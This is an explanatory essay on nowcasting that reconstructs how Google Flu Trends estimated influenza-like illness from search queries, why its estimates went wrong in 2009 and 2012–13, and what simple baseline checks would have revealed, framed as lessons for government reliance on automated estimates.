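# What nowcasting failures teach about trusting AI in government decisions

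## What is nowcasting, and how do government decisions come to depend on it?

Nowcasting means estimating the present or very recent state of something before the official measurement arrives. The word combines "now" and "forecasting", and meteorologists used it long before economists did, according to Giannone, Reichlin and colleagues in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*. Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues (2012) point out in *Nowcasting with Daily Data* that economists, unlike weather forecasters, have to predict the present as well as the future, because key economic statistics come out late and are later revised.

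Health agencies nowcast flu and the spread of new virus variants, and central banks nowcast economic growth. Several nowcasts matched past data closely but then went wrong in use. The best known is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from Google searches until 2015. These failures matter beyond nowcasting because public agencies also use chains of databases and AI models to settle questions about individual people, and they often justify this in large part by good results on old data.

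### Where the official flu figure comes from

The US flu figure comes from ILINet, a network of health care providers that report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week the providers count all their patient visits and those for influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or a sore throat. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) used data from nearly 3,000 providers to study the years when that system ran. The network now has about 4,000 providers, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*.

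Dividing ILI visits by all visits gives a percentage for each state. CDC then weights the states by population:

national ILI % = sum over states of (state's ILI % × state's population ÷ national population)

*FluView (ILINet)*, from the Carnegie Mellon University forecasting group Delphi, explains that the weighting keeps a state with many volunteer clinics from counting for more than its share of people. The clinics within a state may still not mirror its population, because participation is voluntary. ILI cases are also not all flu, since no laboratory test is required and a patient with COVID-19 and the right symptoms counts as well.

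*Reporting lag* is the time between an event and its appearance in the official data. CDC's reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday. CDC asks for the numbers by the following Tuesday and publishes them on Friday, so a visit on Sunday has a lag of twelve days and a visit on Saturday has a lag of six. Holidays lengthen the lag, and CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending November 21 came out nine days later, on November 30. Reporting can be much slower for other diseases. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* compares ILINet, where providers report over 80 percent of ILI cases in the week the patients come in, with a dengue system that needs specimens and laboratory work and processes only about 4 percent of cases in the week they begin.

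Friday's number is also provisional. Some providers report late or correct what they sent, and CDC includes the changes in later releases. Kandula and Shaman found that the percentages settle no sooner than two or three weeks after the week in question, and that a few revisions come months afterwards. The version of a data series as it stood on a given date is called a *vintage*. For the week ending December 27, 2025, the first vintage of CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season* had 206,056 ILI visits out of 2,412,639, and a weighted share of 8.2 percent. A vintage that runs to early March 2026 had 215,254 out of 2,538,909 for the same week, and a weighted share of 8.3 percent.

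So more than 126,000 visits were reported late, and the percentage hardly moved. Other official figures can change much more. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* first gave a flu hospitalization rate of 8.4 per 100,000 people for that same December week, and three reports later it gave 12.8, about 50% higher. This is probably because late clinic reports add to both the numerator and the denominator of the ILI percentage, which changes little if those clinics resemble the ones that reported on time. A rate per 100,000 residents has a fixed denominator, so every case reported late makes the first figure too low.

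Even for ILI, first-release errors can be much larger than the small national revision suggests. Kandula and Shaman's numbers for 2009–10 to 2014–15, leaving out one unusual season, imply a typical first-release error of about 0.2 percentage points for the country but about 0.8 points for the region that includes California. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, found that early figures are generally too low near the start of a flu season and too high towards its end. An official who acts in the middle of a season has only these early figures to go on.

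### What a nowcast adds, and what it has to beat

A *nowcast* is an estimate of a present or very recent value whose official measurement arrives later. Someone who used search queries on the evening of December 27, 2025 to estimate that week's ILI share would have produced one, nine days before CDC's holiday-delayed report. The *reference data* are the slower, more trusted measurements against which people later check the estimate, in this case the settled ILINet percentages. People often call such data "ground truth", but that term overstates the reliability of a voluntary survey of symptoms.

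A nowcast has to be more accurate than a *baseline model*, a simple method used for comparison, as well as early. The usual baseline carries the last official figure forward. ILINet stood at 6.0 percent for the week before Christmas 2025, so this baseline would have missed the following week's 8.3 percent by 2.3 points. In early October the share was 1.6 percent two weeks running, and the baseline would have been exactly right to one decimal place. This baseline is therefore hardest to beat when the share is steady, and an accuracy score averaged over a whole year can hide how a nowcast does in the few weeks when it is needed.

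The choice of vintage matters just as much in a test. If researchers test a nowcast on old seasons using the final, corrected data, they give it information that nobody had at the time. Brooks and colleagues therefore insist on using the version available on the day, which anyone can retrieve from Delphi's archive.

A good substitute can be more reliable than an early official figure. Delphi compared the first release of hospital flu admissions with a separate, faster series from emergency departments, and the emergency series better predicted the final admissions figure.

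A nowcast is usually one step in a series. Brooks and colleagues describe a procedure in which one model estimates how CDC will revise past weeks, a nowcast fills in the current week from those estimates, and a forecasting model then predicts the weeks ahead. If a health department orders supplies based on the forecast, the whole process is a *linked pipeline*, a chain in which each system's output becomes the next one's input, ending in a decision. A benefits office also has a linked pipeline if it matches claims against tax records, feeds the matches into a risk score and stops payments to people who score above a certain level. Each step uses the previous output more or less as given. Brooks and colleagues warn, for instance, that a forecaster who treats provisional flu figures as final will be too confident about the weeks ahead, even if the forecasting model is sound.

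### When the data change under a model

Developers fit a model to data from one period and use it in another. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data they built it on and the data they use it on. It has three main kinds, which we can distinguish using X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely an outcome is given a particular input.

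Suppose a clinic wants to predict from a patient's booking form whether the visit will count as influenza-like illness (ILI). X is the information on the form, including age, symptoms and any test results, and Y is whether the visit counts as ILI.

- P(X) changes if a neighbouring practice closes and its elderly patients move over. The clinic now gets a different mix of forms, though any given form means what it meant before. The danger is that the model has seen few forms like the new ones.
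- P(Y) changes when flu season arrives. Nationally, ILI went from 1.6 percent of visits in early October 2025 to 8.3 percent in late December. Patients with ILI fill in the form as they always did, and there are simply more of them.
- P(Y|X) changed on October 3, 2021, when CDC dropped the words "without a known cause other than influenza" from its definition of ILI. A patient with a fever, a cough and a positive COVID-19 test did not count on Saturday and did count on Sunday. This is *concept drift*: the same input comes to mean something else.

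The last two items on the list overlap, because a change in P(Y) also changes P(Y|X). Suppose that 90 percent of ILI patients tick "fever" on the form and 5 percent of other patients do (invented numbers). By Bayes' rule, a tick means a 23 percent chance of ILI when ILI makes up 1.6 percent of visits, and a 62 percent chance when it makes up 8.3 percent. The clinic can correct for this with arithmetic as soon as it knows the new share of ILI visits, because the way ILI patients fill in forms hasn't changed. There is no such shortcut for the new definition, so someone has to notice the change, collect cases labelled under the new rule and refit the model.

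Concept drift is also hard to detect from the inputs. The booking forms of October 2021 could have looked just like those of September even though the right answers had changed. The change would show only in the outcomes, which arrive after the reporting lag.

### From a number on a page to a decision

Governments come to depend on estimates like these because decisions are due before the data are available. How much harm an error does depends on how tightly the agency has tied its action to the estimate.

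A government decision depends on a nowcast most loosely when the figure only informs an official. At the end of 2022, CDC's nowcast estimated that XBB.1.5, an offshoot of the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, made up about 41 percent of US infections, with a range of 23 to 61 percent. A week later, after more virus samples had been sequenced, CDC cut the estimate for that same week to 18 percent, below the original range. CDC's *COVID Data Tracker Weekly Review* (2023) explains the revision and adds that the agency's advice to the public stayed the same. Such an error misdirects attention and may slightly damage the agency's credibility. But an official still decides whether to act on the estimate, and can also look at hospital admissions or wait a week.

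A decision can be tied more tightly to a figure by having an action triggered when the figure crosses a threshold. Thresholds appeal to administrators because everyone can see the rule in advance and nobody has to argue each case. CDC tied its advice on COVID-19 precautions to a published level for each county, and in December 2021 federal officials tied shipments of antibody drugs to an estimate of Omicron's share. The size of an error then matters less than whether it moves the estimate across the threshold. CDC's threshold for elevated flu activity in the 2025–26 season was an ILI share of 3.1 percent. (CDC calls this the "national baseline", which is unrelated to a baseline model.) In late December, when the share was 8.3 percent, an estimate of 6.0 percent would have been badly wrong but would have changed nothing, because both figures are far above the threshold. A month earlier, the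 share was close enough to 3.1 percent that an error of a tenth of a point could have put the estimate on the wrong side.

That was Thanksgiving week. CDC put the share at 2.9 percent in one version of the data and 3.0 percent in the next ones, up from 2.5 percent the week before. ILI visits rose by about 6 percent, but total visits fell by about 14 percent, presumably because people put off routine appointments over the holiday. If total visits had held steady, the unweighted share would have risen only from about 2.5 to 2.65 percent, so most of the increase came from the drop in total visits. Brooks and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier years and note that it can push the share over CDC's threshold unexpectedly. They also found that later revisions can move a week back across the threshold, by which time a rule tied to it would already have taken effect.

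Governments depend most closely on a system when it decides individual cases, such as whether to stop a family's benefit or flag a traveller. *Delegation* means letting a system's output take effect, always or nearly always, without a person deciding the case afresh. In a national percentage, one clinic's overcount can offset another's undercount, but a benefit wrongly paid to one person does not make up for one wrongly refused to another. A system that is right 99 times in 100 gets 10,000 cases wrong in a million, and each error affects someone who may have no idea that a model was involved.

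Nowcasting is an imperfect guide to systems of this kind, mainly because a nowcast can eventually be checked against an official figure, while many decisions about individuals cannot. The ILINet number is published on Friday and revised over the following weeks, and anyone can then work out how wrong the estimate was. If an agency refuses a claim, no later release shows whether the claimant was entitled to it. Appeals reveal some of the mistakes, but people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received. An agency can therefore run a system for years without anyone knowing its error rate.

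## How did Google Flu Trends work, and why did its estimates go wrong?

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 and ran it as a public website until August 2015. Researchers have documented its errors in detail but still disagree about the causes, partly because Google did not disclose which searches it used to make the estimates.

### From searches to an estimate

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the original model. Five of the six authors worked at Google and one at CDC. They wanted to estimate P, the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, from Q, the share of Google searches that have to do with ILI. They did not decide for themselves which searches those were. They had a computer find the ones that had risen and fallen with CDC's figures in the past:

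1. They took the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2008 and counted how often people typed each one, week by week and state by state. They divided each count by all the searches in that place and week, so that growth in the use of Google would not look like an epidemic.
2. They tested every query on its own in each of CDC's nine regions. For each region they had 128 weeks of CDC data. They fitted a model to 96 of the weeks and compared its estimates with CDC's figures for the other 32, and did this four times so that every week served once as a check. A query's score was an average of the 36 correlations that came out.
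3. They ranked the queries by score and added them together from the top down, looking for the number of queries that gave the best estimates. The answer was 45.
4. They fitted one equation to the combined 45 queries, using all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions).

The equation is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + error, where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

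Suppose, using invented values, that β0 is 1.4 and β1 is 1. In a week when 0.5 percent of searches are on the list, logit(Q) is −5.29. Adding 1.4 gives a logit(P) of −3.89, or a P of 2.0 percent. If the list's share of searches doubles to 1 percent, the estimate rises to 3.9 percent, whether twice as many people are ill or the number of ill people stays the same and the news prompts healthy people to search. If illness doubles but half of the ill people search for something that isn't on the list, the estimate stays at 2.0 percent.

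Q is a plain sum, so one popular query can change it substantially. If one query supplies a quarter of Q and people start typing it twice as often, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.5 percent even if nothing else changes.

The model did very well when Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on 42 weeks of data they had set aside, from March 2007 to May 2008. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's regional figures. The team also sent CDC preliminary estimates every week during the 2007–08 season, one to two weeks ahead of CDC's own reports.

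The 2009 paper on Google Flu Trends anticipated some of the trouble. It warned that worried healthy people might search for flu during a pandemic and push the estimate up, and that even the recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alarm. It presented the system as a reason to investigate further and said it was no replacement for ordinary surveillance. Kandula and Shaman think that critics later judged the system "against goals it was not designed to meet". That is a fair defense of the paper, but Google's engineers also had public health officials in mind as users, and knew that these officials rely partly on expected flu levels when deciding how to stock and distribute vaccine.

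### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared ten seasons of estimates with CDC's figures and with visits to New York City's emergency departments. Their first measure was R², the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. The 2008 model's national R² was 0.91 over the period Google used to fit it and 0.64 afterwards. R² fell further in smaller areas, from 0.79 to 0.27 in the Mid-Atlantic states and from 0.89 to 0.03 in New York. For the model that replaced it in September 2009, the national R² fell from 0.94 to 0.73.

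They also measured excess illness. This is the part of the ILI share that lies above the normal level for the time of year, added up over the weeks of an outbreak. These are the national figures from Olson and colleagues:

| Outbreak | Model in use | Measured peak | Estimated peak | Estimated excess ÷ measured excess | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2008 model | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
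| Autumn 2009 | 2009 model | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Winter 2012–13 | 2009 model | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 | 0.90 |

The 2008 model missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic almost completely. From May to August 2009, its national estimates stayed below the normal level. Influenza-like illness reached 14.3 percent of emergency department visits in New York City, while the model's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4 percent.

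In 2012–13 Google overestimated flu instead, and the table understates the error because Google's peak and CDC's came three weeks apart. According to *Google Disease Trends*, the Google engineers' own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, Google's estimate for the week of January 13, 2013, was 10.56 percent, when CDC's figure had already dropped to 4.52 percent. The engineers write that the start and peak of a season mattered more to them than its size, but the model did badly on those too. By the threshold that Olson and colleagues used, Google's estimates put the start of the season eight weeks too early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13.

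The overestimates began well before they made the news. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. In the first week of 2012 it was about 65 percent above CDC's figure. Copeland and colleagues put that week's error at 1.13 percentage points (2.86 percent against 1.74). Because flu was scarce that winter, even a small error in percentage points was large relative to CDC's figure.

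Copeland and colleagues also call it the largest national error between the 2008 launch and the 2012–13 season, which is doubtful. The peaks in the table imply that the 2008 model was off by about 1.2 points in spring 2009. When Google introduced its new model that September, it also replaced the old estimates on its website with the new model's estimates for the same weeks. Copeland and colleagues probably used the replacements, which don't show what officials could see at the time.

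The R² column shows why some people thought the system was working. R² is 0.90 or higher for all three outbreaks because it measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of whether their values match. An estimate that was always double the true figure would have an R² of 1. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by researchers at Google and CDC, concluded that both models had "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic, but also reported that the 2008 model's typical error had tripled.

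Correlation can also change a lot depending on which weeks are included. For the spring wave, Cook and colleagues calculated a correlation of only 0.29 between the 2008 model and CDC's figures, while the R² of 0.91 in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. They started their period a month earlier and left out the two weeks of heaviest news coverage, which probably explains most of the gap.

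Google Flu Trends underestimated flu in 2009 and overestimated it in 2013, so users had no simple way to correct its estimates. An official who had learned to adjust them upward in 2009 would have made the 2013 error larger.

### The revisions of 2009, 2013 and 2014

Google launched its second US model on September 24, 2009, about five months after the pandemic virus appeared. The engineers kept the method, added CDC's data from the first months of the pandemic and allowed less common queries. The new model used about 160 queries where the old one had used about 40, and the two had only 11 in common. Cook and colleagues give the make-up of each by search volume:

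| Type of query | Example | 2008 model | 2009 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu | "pnumonia" (a common misspelling) | 42% | 6% |
| Symptoms of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Specific flu symptom | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
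| General flu symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
| Name for flu | "influenza a" | under 1% | 3% |

In the new model, queries containing the word "flu" rose from 2 percent of the volume to 38 percent. Its estimates for spring 2009 had a correlation of 0.95 with CDC's figures, but a close match was to be expected, since the engineers had built the model with data from those same weeks. Even so, it estimated only 28 percent of the excess illness that New York City's emergency departments recorded that spring.

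The 2009 model stayed in place for four years. After the 2012–13 season, Copeland and colleagues announced that they would reduce the influence of queries that surged along with news coverage. They would also replace the single sum Q with Elastic Net, a regression method that gives each query its own weight and sets many of the weights to zero. Lazer and colleagues found that the following season's estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30 percent above CDC's. In the six weeks for which they had estimates from both models, the new model's were about 12 percent lower on average. They could not tell whether the new model captured the relation between searches and illness any better or just lowered all the estimates.

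In October 2014 Google introduced a model that took in CDC's latest figures as the season went on (Stefansen, 2014, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*). This was the last model before Google ended the public estimates in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (August 20, 2015), where it promised the search data to CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard. Researchers still estimate flu from searches, now often combined with official data (*Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, 2025).

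### Searches that tracked winter

One suspected cause is the way Google chose its queries. It had 50 million candidates but only 1,152 data points to test them against. Those points held less information than their number suggests, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other, flu tends to reach the nine regions in the same months, and the data covered only four winters. With so many candidates, a great many will have risen and fallen with those winters without having anything to do with flu.

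Ginsberg and colleagues' ranking of search queries included some that had no connection with flu. "High school basketball" was a topic in the top 100, and the estimates got sharply worse when the researchers added query number 81, "oscar nominations". Of the 55 queries ranked just below those selected for the model, 19 were unrelated to flu, and those 19 made up more than half of the group's search volume.

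The researchers classified all 45 queries they kept as connected with flu, but the connection was often loose. In Cook and colleagues' breakdown, searches about complications, related diseases, antibiotics and remedies made up 82 percent of the 2008 model's volume, and searches about flu symptoms only 8 percent. Bronchitis, strep throat and flu all go around in an ordinary winter, so searches for one can stand in for searches for another. The test on 42 later weeks could not expose this weakness, because those weeks came mostly from another ordinary winter. CDC gave no figures at the time for weeks outside the flu season, so the researchers did not fit the model to summer weeks, and its summer estimates were untested when the pandemic arrived in April.

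This explains the spring 2009 miss well, but it explains the 2012–13 miss much less well. Counting winter searches should produce an estimate of roughly a normal winter's flu, but the model's midwinter estimate was more than double the CDC's figure.

Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, rebuilt the Google Flu Trends method on Google's own query data and refitted it before each season. Two of the four authors worked on Google's Flu Trends team. Their version greatly overestimated illness rates in the mild winter of 2011–12, from December to April. To find out how much each query contributed, they removed it and measured how the estimate changed. The query "rsv" supplied 24.5 percent of the signal on average, followed by "flu symptoms" with only 17.5 percent and then "benzonatate", a cough medicine. RSV is respiratory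 syncytial virus, a different winter infection, though a patient who has it with a fever and a cough still counts as a case of influenza-like illness. Lampos and colleagues blame the method's use of a single sum for all queries, which let a few popular ones dominate the result.

### Changed searching in 2009

Cook and colleagues instead attribute the pandemic miss to a change in how people searched. They ran the model on one query at a time. Estimates from "symptoms of flu" tracked CDC's figures before and during the pandemic. "Symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had tracked them just as closely in earlier years, but in 2009 they gave estimates that were much too low. This is an example of concept drift, because the same amount of searching about bronchitis now went with a higher level of ILI. Nearly every category of query in the 2008 model also gave estimates that were too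 low. The exception was names for flu, which people searched for more than usual in the early months, but these made up only about 1 percent of the model's search volume.

This explanation is incomplete. The model counted mostly searches about complications and related illnesses, so saying that people made fewer of them nearly restates that the estimate was low. Cook and colleagues suggest some deeper reasons. The outbreak came in spring and summer, when people with flu may use different search terms than in winter, and the pattern of complications may have been different. Olson and colleagues add that the patients were unusually young. These changes all came in a single outbreak, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

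The reference data may have shifted too. There is some evidence that in the first weeks of the pandemic people went to the doctor with milder illness than usual, which would have raised CDC's ILI share more than infections alone would have. Part of the gap would then reflect worried patients rather than missing searches. This only partly excuses the model's error, because Google built it to estimate doctor visits.

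A drop in relevant searches can only make the estimates too low. The overestimates after 2011 need some other cause.

### News coverage in 2012–13

Google attributed its 2012–13 error to alarming news reports that led healthy people to search for flu. Its engineers had software that detected and removed sudden jumps in a query, but they had designed it for jumps of three to seven days, which is how long a news story usually affected searches. Copeland and colleagues say the 2012–13 surge lasted the whole season.

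Others suspected the same thing at the time. In January 2013, *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* noted that flu had led the national evening news and that Boston had declared a public health emergency, and it reported signs that these events had biased Google's regional estimates.

The best independent evidence on the effect of news coverage comes from Twitter. In *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (2013), Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze used software trained before the 2012–13 season to separate tweets by or about people who had flu from tweets that only mentioned it. Over the season, the number of infection tweets had a correlation of 0.93 with CDC's figures, compared with 0.75 for a simple count of tweets with flu keywords. The keyword count jumped after a CDC press release on December 3, around New Year when many outlets ran stories about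 the epidemic, and in April when CDC held a press conference about bird flu in China. The number of infection tweets hardly changed at those times. News coverage therefore clearly inflated talk about flu that winter. It probably inflated Google searches to the same extent, but that is an inference.

Ormerod, Nyman and Bentley (2014), in *Nowcasting economic and social data*, tried to find the effect in the searches themselves. They used the Bass model, which economists developed to describe how new products spread. In each period, the chance that someone who hasn't yet searched will do so is

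p + q × (share of people who have already searched)

where p stands for searching independently and q for searching because others do. They fitted this to four seasons in which Google had greatly overestimated flu and four in which it had seemed accurate, and found q relatively higher in the bad seasons. I would not put much weight on this, because one of the "accurate" seasons is the US winter of 2011–12, when the estimates were up to 65 percent too high. There is also a problem with the method. Flu itself spreads from person to person, so searches by people who really are ill can follow the same curve as searches by people copying each other.

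The 2009 revision probably made Google's system more vulnerable to news coverage. It moved most of the weight from searches about complications and medicines to searches about flu and its symptoms. A healthy person who has just watched a report about an epidemic is more likely to look up "early signs of the flu" than "amoxicillin", so the revision that corrected the 2009 error may have made the 2013 error larger.

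Lazer and colleagues argue that news coverage cannot explain why the estimates were already so far off in 2011–12. They also doubt that there was more coverage in 2012–13 than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when the 2009 model did reasonably well. Google's chart comparing news coverage with the model's errors can't settle the question, because its news series appears to begin only in 2010, although the chart is presented as starting in 2004. Good estimates for the winter of 2005–06 and the first months of the pandemic prove little, however, because the engineers had fitted the 2009 model to data from those periods. The autumn of 2009 is a better test, because the model was then running live. Its estimates came out somewhat low despite plenty of news about flu.

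When Google's engineers refitted the same kind of model to data up to 2012, its estimate for the week of January 13, 2013 fell from 10.56 to 8.21 percent. Using Elastic Net lowered the estimate to 5.82 percent. The underlying searches were the same in every case, so more than three-quarters of the error depended on which queries the model counted and how heavily it weighted them. News coverage could still have triggered the error, if the better models happened to rely on queries that the coverage had not affected.

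The results from the version that Lampos and colleagues rebuilt are harder to reconcile with Google's explanation. Its average error was 33.1 percent in 2011–12 and only 9.5 percent in 2012–13, the opposite of what we would expect if news coverage were the main problem. Its results also differed from those of Google's refitted model, whose estimates were still about 80 percent too high in mid-January 2013. The most likely reason is that the two versions used different queries. If so, the size of the error in a given winter depended heavily on which queries the model used.

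### Changes to Google's search page

Lazer and colleagues put more weight on what they call *algorithm dynamics*, meaning that the data a service produces change as its engineers modify it and as people use it differently. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun to suggest related searches, such as flu treatments for someone who looked up flu. In February 2012 it announced that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. People who follow these suggestions add searches to the count without any increase in illness. Google made many other changes, and its search blog listed 86 in June and July 2012 alone.

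The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates had begun by late August 2011. Lazer and colleagues also found that the system's errors rose and fell with searches the new features would have encouraged, such as those for flu treatments and how to tell a cold from flu. But the evidence is indirect. They had to use a public Google tool that covered only national data and returned none of the sample queries Google had published. Worried people might also make the same searches after watching the news.

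Changes made in 2011 cannot explain the miss in 2009 or the overestimates that Ormerod and colleagues list for Switzerland, Germany and Belgium in 2008–09. Nor do they explain why the US error grew from 65 percent in early January 2012 to 134 percent in mid-January 2013, because a permanent change to the search page should inflate the estimates by about the same proportion every winter.

The two explanations may work better together. News coverage could bring more people to Google, and its search suggestions could turn one search into several. The new features would then have produced the moderate overestimates of 2011–12, and public alarm about flu the following winter would have multiplied them. I think this is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but nobody outside Google has been able to test it.

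### What outsiders could not check

Google had good reason to keep the queries secret, because publicity could change how often people searched for them. When the system launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one query as an example, and the engineers immediately saw more people searching for it. Copeland and colleagues concluded that publishing the whole list would distort the estimates and make the service useless. Releasing the old list after the 2009 revision would have carried the same risk, because the 11 queries shared by the two models supplied half of the new model's volume. The case for secrecy became much weaker in 2015, when the public estimates ended. Google then kept the past estimates open to everyone but offered the search data only to partners.

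With the list of queries and their weekly counts, researchers could probably separate the causes of the errors. Searches prompted by the news should rise and fall with the amount of coverage. A new feature on the search page should produce a sudden change on the day Google introduced it, and winter searches should go up every December whether or not there is much flu. Lampos and colleagues came closest to doing this, but their version of the model for 2011–12 had 66 queries, while the live model had about 160. Olson and colleagues say that not having access to the queries made it difficult to identify the reasons for the errors or recommend improvements.

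Google's published files were also an unreliable record of its models' estimates. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years held those of the 2008 model. They could tell only because the Internet Archive had saved an old copy of the website. A second file, supposedly from the 2013 model, listed influenza-like illness at 0.3 percent for a week in October 2013, while the main page listed 1.4 percent. They tried to ask Google about it but could not find anyone who would answer.

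Google's staff also gave conflicting accounts of how they updated the model. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year, and Stefansen wrote in 2014 that it had retrained the original model once a year. Copeland and colleagues wrote that Google had skipped annual updates because the 2009 model was doing well. They also said that Google added Elastic Net and a correction for news coverage after the 2012–13 season, but Stefansen described the 2013–14 model as a retrained one "still using the original method". Outsiders therefore cannot be sure which model produced the 2013–14 estimates or why those estimates were too high.

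## Could ordinary checks have prevented the flu failure?

Outsiders could tell that something was wrong by comparing Google's estimates with CDC's figures, even though they could not see Google's queries. In 2014, Lazer and colleagues compared the accuracy of Google's estimates with that of two simple alternatives. They measured the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in percentage points, over weeks not used to fit the alternatives.

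| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| CDC's earlier figures and the time of year | 0.311 |
| Both of these, plus Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

A model built on out-of-date CDC figures had an error 36 percent smaller than Google's. Adding Google's estimates to the model cut the remaining error by a quarter, so the searches contained information that the older CDC figures lacked. Lazer and colleagues also found that three-week-old CDC data indicated current flu levels better than Google did. This should not have been a surprise, because Goel, Hofman and colleagues had reported in 2010 that Google's estimates were not much more accurate than a simple projection from CDC figures.

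An even simpler check would have exposed the problem. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, divided Google's typical error in each season by that of the usual baseline model, which uses last week's official figure as this week's estimate. A ratio above 1 means that Google did worse than the baseline. The ratio was 1.1 in 2010–11, 3.0 in 2011–12 and 4.5 in 2012–13. Anyone who ran this check in spring 2012 would have known that the model was failing more than six months before it produced the estimates that made it notorious.

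### Why a repeated error is useful

Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Each week's error helped to predict the next, and the errors also varied with the time of year. Forecasters can subtract the predictable part of such errors from their estimates.

The longer official figures take to arrive, the less a forecaster can gain from past errors. Suppose the errors average out to zero in the long run and the correlation between one week's error and the next is r. The best simple correction subtracts r times last week's error, which removes a fraction r² of the mean squared error (the average of the squared misses). If r is 0.8, an invented value, the correction removes 64 percent. If the figures take a week longer to arrive, the forecaster knows only the error from two weeks ago. Its correlation with the current error might be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the correction then removes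 only 41 percent.

### Judging by the figures officials had

Kandula and Shaman objected that most earlier studies, including the one by Lazer and colleagues, had compared Google's estimates only with the CDC's final percentages, which nobody had at the time. They therefore measured both Google's estimates and the CDC's first releases against the final figures, for the country and ten federal regions.

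Excluding 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was 0.364, about 2.5 times the first releases' 0.143, so its typical miss was about 1.6 times as large. The two were almost equally accurate in the region that includes California, but in the Southeast Google's squared error was 7.6 times as large. In 2012–13, Google's squared error across all locations was 33 times that of the first releases.

This comparison puts Google at one disadvantage, because CDC's first release comes out six days after the week ends, while Google's estimate was ready at once. A fairer comparison uses the official figure available on the same day, which is the first release for the week before. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, made this comparison for the whole country from October 2010 to July 2013. Google's squared errors totaled 177.4,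 compared with 17.0 for the previous week's first release, which means typical errors of about 1.1 and 0.3 percentage points. Kandula and Shaman are right about how to run the test, but Google's original system still does worse than the official figure when the test is run that way.

More importantly, their reply also shows a way to correct Google's estimates. For each week, they gave a random forest seven numbers: CDC's three latest figures, Google's estimates for the same three weeks, and Google's estimate for the current week. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past weeks into groups with similar numbers and returns the average outcome for the current week's group. The model could learn, for instance, that 6 percent from Google usually meant about 4 percent from CDC if Google's recent estimates had been two points too high. They refitted it every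 week, using only data from before the week it was estimating.

The correction cut Google's mean squared error by 44 percent overall, again excluding 2012–13. For that season, the cut was 80 percent according to the paper's abstract and 89 percent according to its table of results, from 5.75 to 0.62. But a forecast from CDC's first releases alone had an error of 0.43 that season, so an official would have done better to ignore Google. Part of the improvement probably comes from how random forests work. They average past outcomes, so their estimates cannot exceed the highest official figure in their data. This protects against an absurd input, but it would also understate an epidemic worse than any on record.

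Kandula and Shaman also write that the corrected series was more accurate than CDC's own first releases, but their numbers do not seem to support this. The errors they use for the first releases in that comparison match the errors of their one-week-ahead forecasts from official data. Elsewhere they report errors for the first releases themselves, and these are smaller than the corrected series' errors in four of five seasons. The two sets of errors do not differ because they cover different weeks, since Google's errors are nearly identical in both places. The corrected series did beat the one-week-ahead forecasts in every season except 2012–13, and this is the more relevant test for a nowcast because an official could have had those forecasts on the same day.

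The corrected estimates also improved forecasts of the following weeks. The mean squared error, averaged over forecasts one to four weeks ahead, fell from 0.761 to 0.605, with improvements in every season and in all but two regions. Much of the improvement comes from the extra week of data, which turns a four-week forecast into a three-week one, but supplying that week is the purpose of a nowcast. Google's uncorrected estimates made little difference in most seasons and ruined the forecasts in 2012–13.

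All of this is hindsight, because Kandula and Shaman published in 2019 and knew which season had gone wrong when they chose the type of model and the number of past weeks to include. Refitting every week keeps future data out of the model, but it doesn't remove that advantage. They do write that their own search-based nowcasts had no large errors in the 2017–18 and 2018–19 seasons, when outbreaks were unusually large and long. That is better evidence, though they give it only one sentence.

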